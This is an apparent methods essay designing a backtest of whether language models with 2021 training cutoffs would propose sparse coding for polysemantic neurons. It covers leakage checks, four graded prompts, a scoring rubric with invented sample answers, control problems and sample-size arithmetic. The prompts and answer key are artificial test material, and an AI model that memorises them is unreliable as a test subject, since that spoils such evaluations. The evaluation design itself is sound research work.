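The February cutoff gives the hardest test because it excludes the paper by Yun and colleagues, though it still allows similar work by Gabriel Goh, who used a sparse dictionary on a network's summary vector in 2016. The December cutoff shows what the literature before 2022 made possible, but a correct answer could be mostly recall. The September cutoff is the fairest for comparing the model with the people who connected sparse coding to polysemantic neurons, but it is also the most exposed to leakage, because drafts of *Toy Models of Superposition* circulated before publication and somebody may have mentioned the idea in public.

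An examiner who could test only two models should choose ones with training cutoffs of February and December 2021. If the December model did better, the BERT paper would be the obvious explanation, but the model's training data would also include ten months of other text. To test the paper's effect separately, the examiner could train a copy of the February model a little further on the BERT paper alone. If the copy did no better than the original, the paper probably doesn't help much. An improvement would be harder to interpret, since this extra training gives the paper far more weight than it would have in an ordinary corpus.

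Existing models with early cutoffs are mostly too small for this test. The *SciTBERT* (2026) family has a model for every year from 2013 to 2025, but each has only 149 million parameters and fills in missing words instead of writing answers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish models, describes the TiMaGPT series, which has cutoffs from 2011 to 2022 and generates text, but its models are the size of the smallest GPT-2 and learned from Wikipedia and news. The design therefore assumes somebody trains a larger model on scientific text.

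### Finding out what the model knows

The examiner should first ask the model some direct questions, in sessions separate from the test. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a similar check. The experimenters gave fourteen models a description of each problem's input and output variables, with no data, and asked for the published formula. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all fourteen models and 46 were recalled by none. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1%.

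Here the examiner could ask three things:

- What is sparse coding, and what do people use it for?
- How have researchers tried to break up the hidden activations of BERT?
- What have researchers learned by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of large language models?

If a model can't answer the first question, we can't expect it to recommend the method. A good answer to the second would show that the model can recall the BERT paper. The third is about work from after all three cutoffs, so a good answer would reveal a leak.

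A model may still use knowledge that it fails to produce on request. Another way to look for leakage is to compare a model's results on papers from before and after its cutoff. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, made this comparison and found that models did not do consistently better on the earlier papers. *FIRE-Bench* describes the check as coarse, because nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows exactly what the training data contained. The check also requires many papers, so it can't show whether a model has seen the answer to a particular question.

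### Four prompts

The first prompt describes only the symptom:

> A trained network classifies images. We want to understand one of its layers by working out what each neuron responds to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. We can record the layer's activations on as many images as we like. How could we find the separate properties of an image that this layer represents? Propose one method, explain why it should work, and say how we could tell if it had failed.

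The prompt limits the model to one method because a model that listed twenty would probably include sparse coding somewhere. It includes requests for a reason and a check so that a model doesn't lose credit for leaving out something nobody requested. The prompt also allows the model to suggest retraining the network, as researchers did in 2020.

We would learn the most about the model if it proposed sparse coding here. To do so, it would have to work out, or at least guess, that the layer represents more properties than it has neurons and that each property is usually absent. It would also have to think of a method that fits.

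The second prompt adds one sentence before the question:

> We suspect that the layer represents many more properties than it has neurons.

This should steer the model away from principal component analysis, but the model still has to realise that the properties are rare. If it succeeds here after failing on the first prompt, it probably failed the first time because it lacked the diagnosis.

The third prompt adds the remaining premises:

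> We also suspect that each property has its own direction in activation space, that the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the properties present in an image, and that each image has only a few of the properties.

These sentences put the equation x = Da into words. Success would show that the model can name a method for a problem somebody else has formulated. That is useful, but it would not show that the model can formulate the problem itself, which seems to have been the difficult step in 2022.

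The fourth prompt keeps all these hints and replaces the request for a method with a choice:

> Choose one of the following and say how you would set it up: principal component analysis, independent component analysis, k-means clustering, non-negative matrix factorisation, sparse coding, linear probes, retraining the network with a penalty on active neurons, or none of these.

This prompt tests recognition, which Wu and colleagues found easier for models than proposing a method unaided. Random guessing would be right one time in eight. The examiner should shuffle the list for each session and also try adding the list to the first prompt alone. If the model picks sparse coding without the other hints, it can recognise that the method suits the symptom, even if it doesn't propose the method unprompted.

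None of the prompts contains "superposition" or "dictionary". To measure how much the word "superposition" helps, the examiner could run another version of the second prompt that ends "which some researchers call superposition". The extra phrase adds no information about the problem, so any improvement would come from the literature that uses the term.

Some early-cutoff models can only continue a text. For these, the examiner could rewrite each prompt as the start of a paper that breaks off at "To find these properties, we".

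Each attempt should begin in a new session, with no follow-up questions. King recommends recording who contributed what to a machine's discovery, and distinguishes routine help, such as replacing a reagent bottle, from supplying the decisive insight. A follow-up question about whether the properties might be rare would count as supplying the insight.

### A scoring guide

The examiner should write the scoring guide before seeing any answers. This one measures how close an answer comes to the target, and its example answers are invented.

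| Score | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no use of sparsity | "Run principal component analysis and look at the main components." |
| 1 | Mentions sparsity or sparse coding without saying what to learn | "Sparse methods may help to separate the meanings." |
| 2 | Describes each activation vector with a few learned directions, but doesn't ask for more directions than neurons | "Learn 512 directions for the 512 neurons, so that each image uses only a few." |
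| 3 | Asks for more directions than neurons | "Learn 4,000 directions for the 512 neurons, so that each image uses only a few." |
| 4 | Also explains why | "The layer probably represents thousands of properties, most of them absent from any one image." |
| 5 | Also names a check that could fail | "First try it on artificial data made from directions we know." |

A score of 3 or more counts as a hit, whatever the model calls the method. A sparse, overcomplete version of independent component analysis would qualify. So would the wide autoencoder that Cunningham and colleagues used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The autoencoder's hidden layer is a chosen multiple of the size of the layer under study.

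An automatic keyword search would therefore be a poor grader. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested programs that check whether an idea is already known, using 400 known ideas disguised to four different degrees. A program that relied only on wording recognized 90 of the 100 most lightly disguised ideas and none of the other 300.

Scoring by keywords can also give an answer credit it doesn't deserve. An answer that cited sparse coding as a theory of the brain and recommended retraining the network so that fewer neurons fire would score 1 here, even if the advice were sensible.

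The guide shouldn't require details that happened to appear in the original work. Du and Chung's guide for one paper has 11 points. One requires the agents to find the network's plans in a particular kind of memory cell, and another requires a particular kind of probe. Points like these partly measure whether the agents made the same technical choices as the original researchers. A guide for sparse coding that required an L1 penalty would have the same problem.

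### What counts as a check

For the fifth point, the answer must describe a result that would show the method had failed. Looking at the images that activate each direction most strongly isn't quite enough, because people can find a theme in almost any short list.

The best check available in 2021 was probably a test on artificial data with known directions, which the Conjecture researchers later used in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The model would also earn the point for proposing a comparison with an untrained network. Heap and colleagues note that single neurons in a random network may respond to several concepts too, so the symptom in the first prompt doesn't prove that the network has learned anything complicated.

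Another good check is to remove a direction from the activations and see what changes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports such a test on autoencoder features that were much more active than usual just before a particular token. Removing the feature harmed predictions of that token more than other predictions for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The association with a token was therefore informative, but wrong or unconfirmed more than half the time.

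### Credit for other good ideas

Graders should give a second score, from 0 to 3, for the quality of the proposal. An unworkable proposal would get 0, and one that solves part of the problem would get 1. A proposal that a specialist would have thought worth trying at the cutoff date would get 2. It would get 3 if it also anticipated a serious weakness, such as the possibility that two runs will learn different directions.

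A proposal to train a network without polysemantic neurons would score at least 2. That approach later failed, but nobody knew that in 2021. Linear probes would usually score 1, because they need labels. The examiner should report both scores, since a model could do badly on the first and well on the second.

### Blind grading

The graders shouldn't know which model, cutoff or prompt produced an answer, or whether a person wrote it. The examiner should also fix the full set of answers before grading starts, so that no one is tempted to drop an awkward answer or run the model a few more times. Mao (2026) did this with machine-generated questions about astronomy in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*.

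Graders may disagree more than expected. Mao asked two people to judge what later papers had done with each of 90 research questions. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.17. Leading language models had a kappa of 0.60 with one another, so checking only the models would have made the labels seem much more reliable. Deciding whether an answer proposes more directions than neurons should be easier, but the examiner should measure human agreement on a trial batch before trusting a model to grade the rest.

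The percentage of answers on which graders agree can be misleading when hits are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two graders each mark 5 of 100 answers as hits but have none in common. They agree on the other 90 answers, fewer than the 90.5 expected on average if each had picked 5 at random, so kappa is slightly below zero.

The batch should also contain near misses, to catch graders who are too generous. One of the programs in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* flagged all 400 disguised ideas, but it also flagged 96% of the ideas it should have passed.

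### Problems where sparse coding is wrong

A model might recommend sparse coding for almost anything. The examiner should therefore include problems that sound similar but call for a different answer, such as these:

- A network with 200 neurons predicts the weather from eight measurements, and most neurons respond to several of them. There are fewer properties than neurons, and all eight are always present. Since the measurements are known, a simple regression would show how each neuron depends on them.
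- A researcher has 10,000 requests with labels saying which are harmful, and wants to detect harmful requests from a network's activations. A linear probe is the natural first choice.
- Two kinds of text always produce identical activations in a layer, and a researcher wants to tell them apart using that layer alone. No method can do this, so the right answer is to look at an earlier layer.

The weather problem is the most useful control because its wording can follow the first prompt almost exactly. To answer it correctly, the model has to detect that the assumptions behind sparse coding don't hold there.

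### Changing the words

The examiner should also pose the real problem in different words, such as a chemical version with nearly the same mathematics. In this version, a factory has an array of gas sensors, each of which responds to several unrelated chemicals, and the manager wants to know which chemicals are in the air.

Neuroscience papers often mention neurons and sparse coding together, so a model might propose sparse coding for polysemantic neurons only because it associates the two terms. That explanation would be less likely if the model also proposed sparse coding for the sensors. Failure on the sensors would be harder to interpret, since rewording a problem can make it more difficult for other reasons.

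*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) shows that disguising a test helps but can fail. The experimenters gave current models ten biology tasks without the data needed to solve them, then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. In one task the models still recognised the study from its background and remembered its main finding. On the other nine, accuracy fell from 85% to 22% for the Claude models and to 20% for the GPT models, so the models had evidently been getting the answers from the names.

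### Comparing the model with people

Human answers would show how hard the prompts are. It would be hard to find people who know some machine learning but haven't heard of sparse autoencoders. Researchers in signal processing or statistics may be the best candidates. The examiner should wait until they have answered before asking what they already knew about the method, because asking first would give them a hint.

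Thirty answers from one model are more like thirty answers from one person who forgets the question each time than like answers from thirty people. A fair test would compare the model's hit rate with the share of people who get a hit on their first attempt.

A modern twin of the model, like the one that Levine and colleagues built for talkie, would be another useful comparison.

### How many samples

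All the numbers in this part are invented, except those from Mao. Suppose the model gets no hits in 30 attempts at the first prompt. Its true hit rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 30 misses in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 9.5%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a hit.

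These limits apply only to the exact wording used, since another phrasing of the same problem might produce hits immediately. Ten phrasings with 30 attempts each would be more informative than 300 attempts with one phrasing.

A single proposal of sparse coding means little if the model had many attempts. Suppose a model picks at random from 50 well-known methods, including sparse coding. It will name sparse coding 2% of the time, and in 100 attempts it has an 87% chance of naming it at least once.

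Mao's results show why a random baseline is useful for judging foresight. Later papers answered 15% of the questions that a language model had written, but also 11% of the questions Mao had made by inserting the findings of randomly chosen papers into a template.

Suppose the model gets 12 hits in 40 attempts (30%) on the real problem and 4 in 40 (10%) on the weather problem. If the true rates were the same, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 37 percentage points.

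If the true rates were 30% and 10%, the examiner would need about 62 attempts at each problem for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If they were 15% and 10%, the examiner would need nearly 700. Mao's comparison was also too small, since it used ten questions and confirming one system's apparent lead would have taken about 209 per system.

### What the results would mean

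| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Many hits on the first prompt at the February 2021 cutoff, few on the control problems | The model recognised that sparse coding fits the problem |
| Few hits before the second or third prompt | The model could match a method to a stated problem but couldn't diagnose the problem |
| Hits only with the list | The model could recognise the method but didn't think of it |
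| As many hits on the control problems as on the real one | The model recommends sparse coding indiscriminately |
| Many hits with the December 2021 cutoff, few with February | The model probably drew on the BERT paper |
| No hits, even with the list | The model is too weak for the test to show much |

The second result would fit the events of 2022 best. It would also make failure on the first prompt more informative, because success on the third would show that the model had learned the method and could apply it.

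Even the first result wouldn't show that the model could invent a method. King accepts that rediscovery can help establish a system's competence but denies that it establishes creativity. He considers a test with an early cutoff stronger than ordinary rediscovery, and a test on an unsolved problem stronger still.

None of these results would measure a general ability to carry methods between fields, either. More attempts would give a more precise hit rate, but only for this one problem. If a model solved one randomly chosen problem, a standard 95% interval for the share of all such problems it can solve would run from 2.5% to 100%. With 12 successes on 20 problems, the interval would narrow to between 36% and 81%. The set of problems should include transfers that looked promising but failed, because otherwise a model could do well by always recommending that people borrow a method.

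This problem also wasn't chosen at random. The literatures on sparse coding and polysemantic neurons both use the word "neuron", so a model that succeeded here might do much worse when the two fields share no vocabulary.
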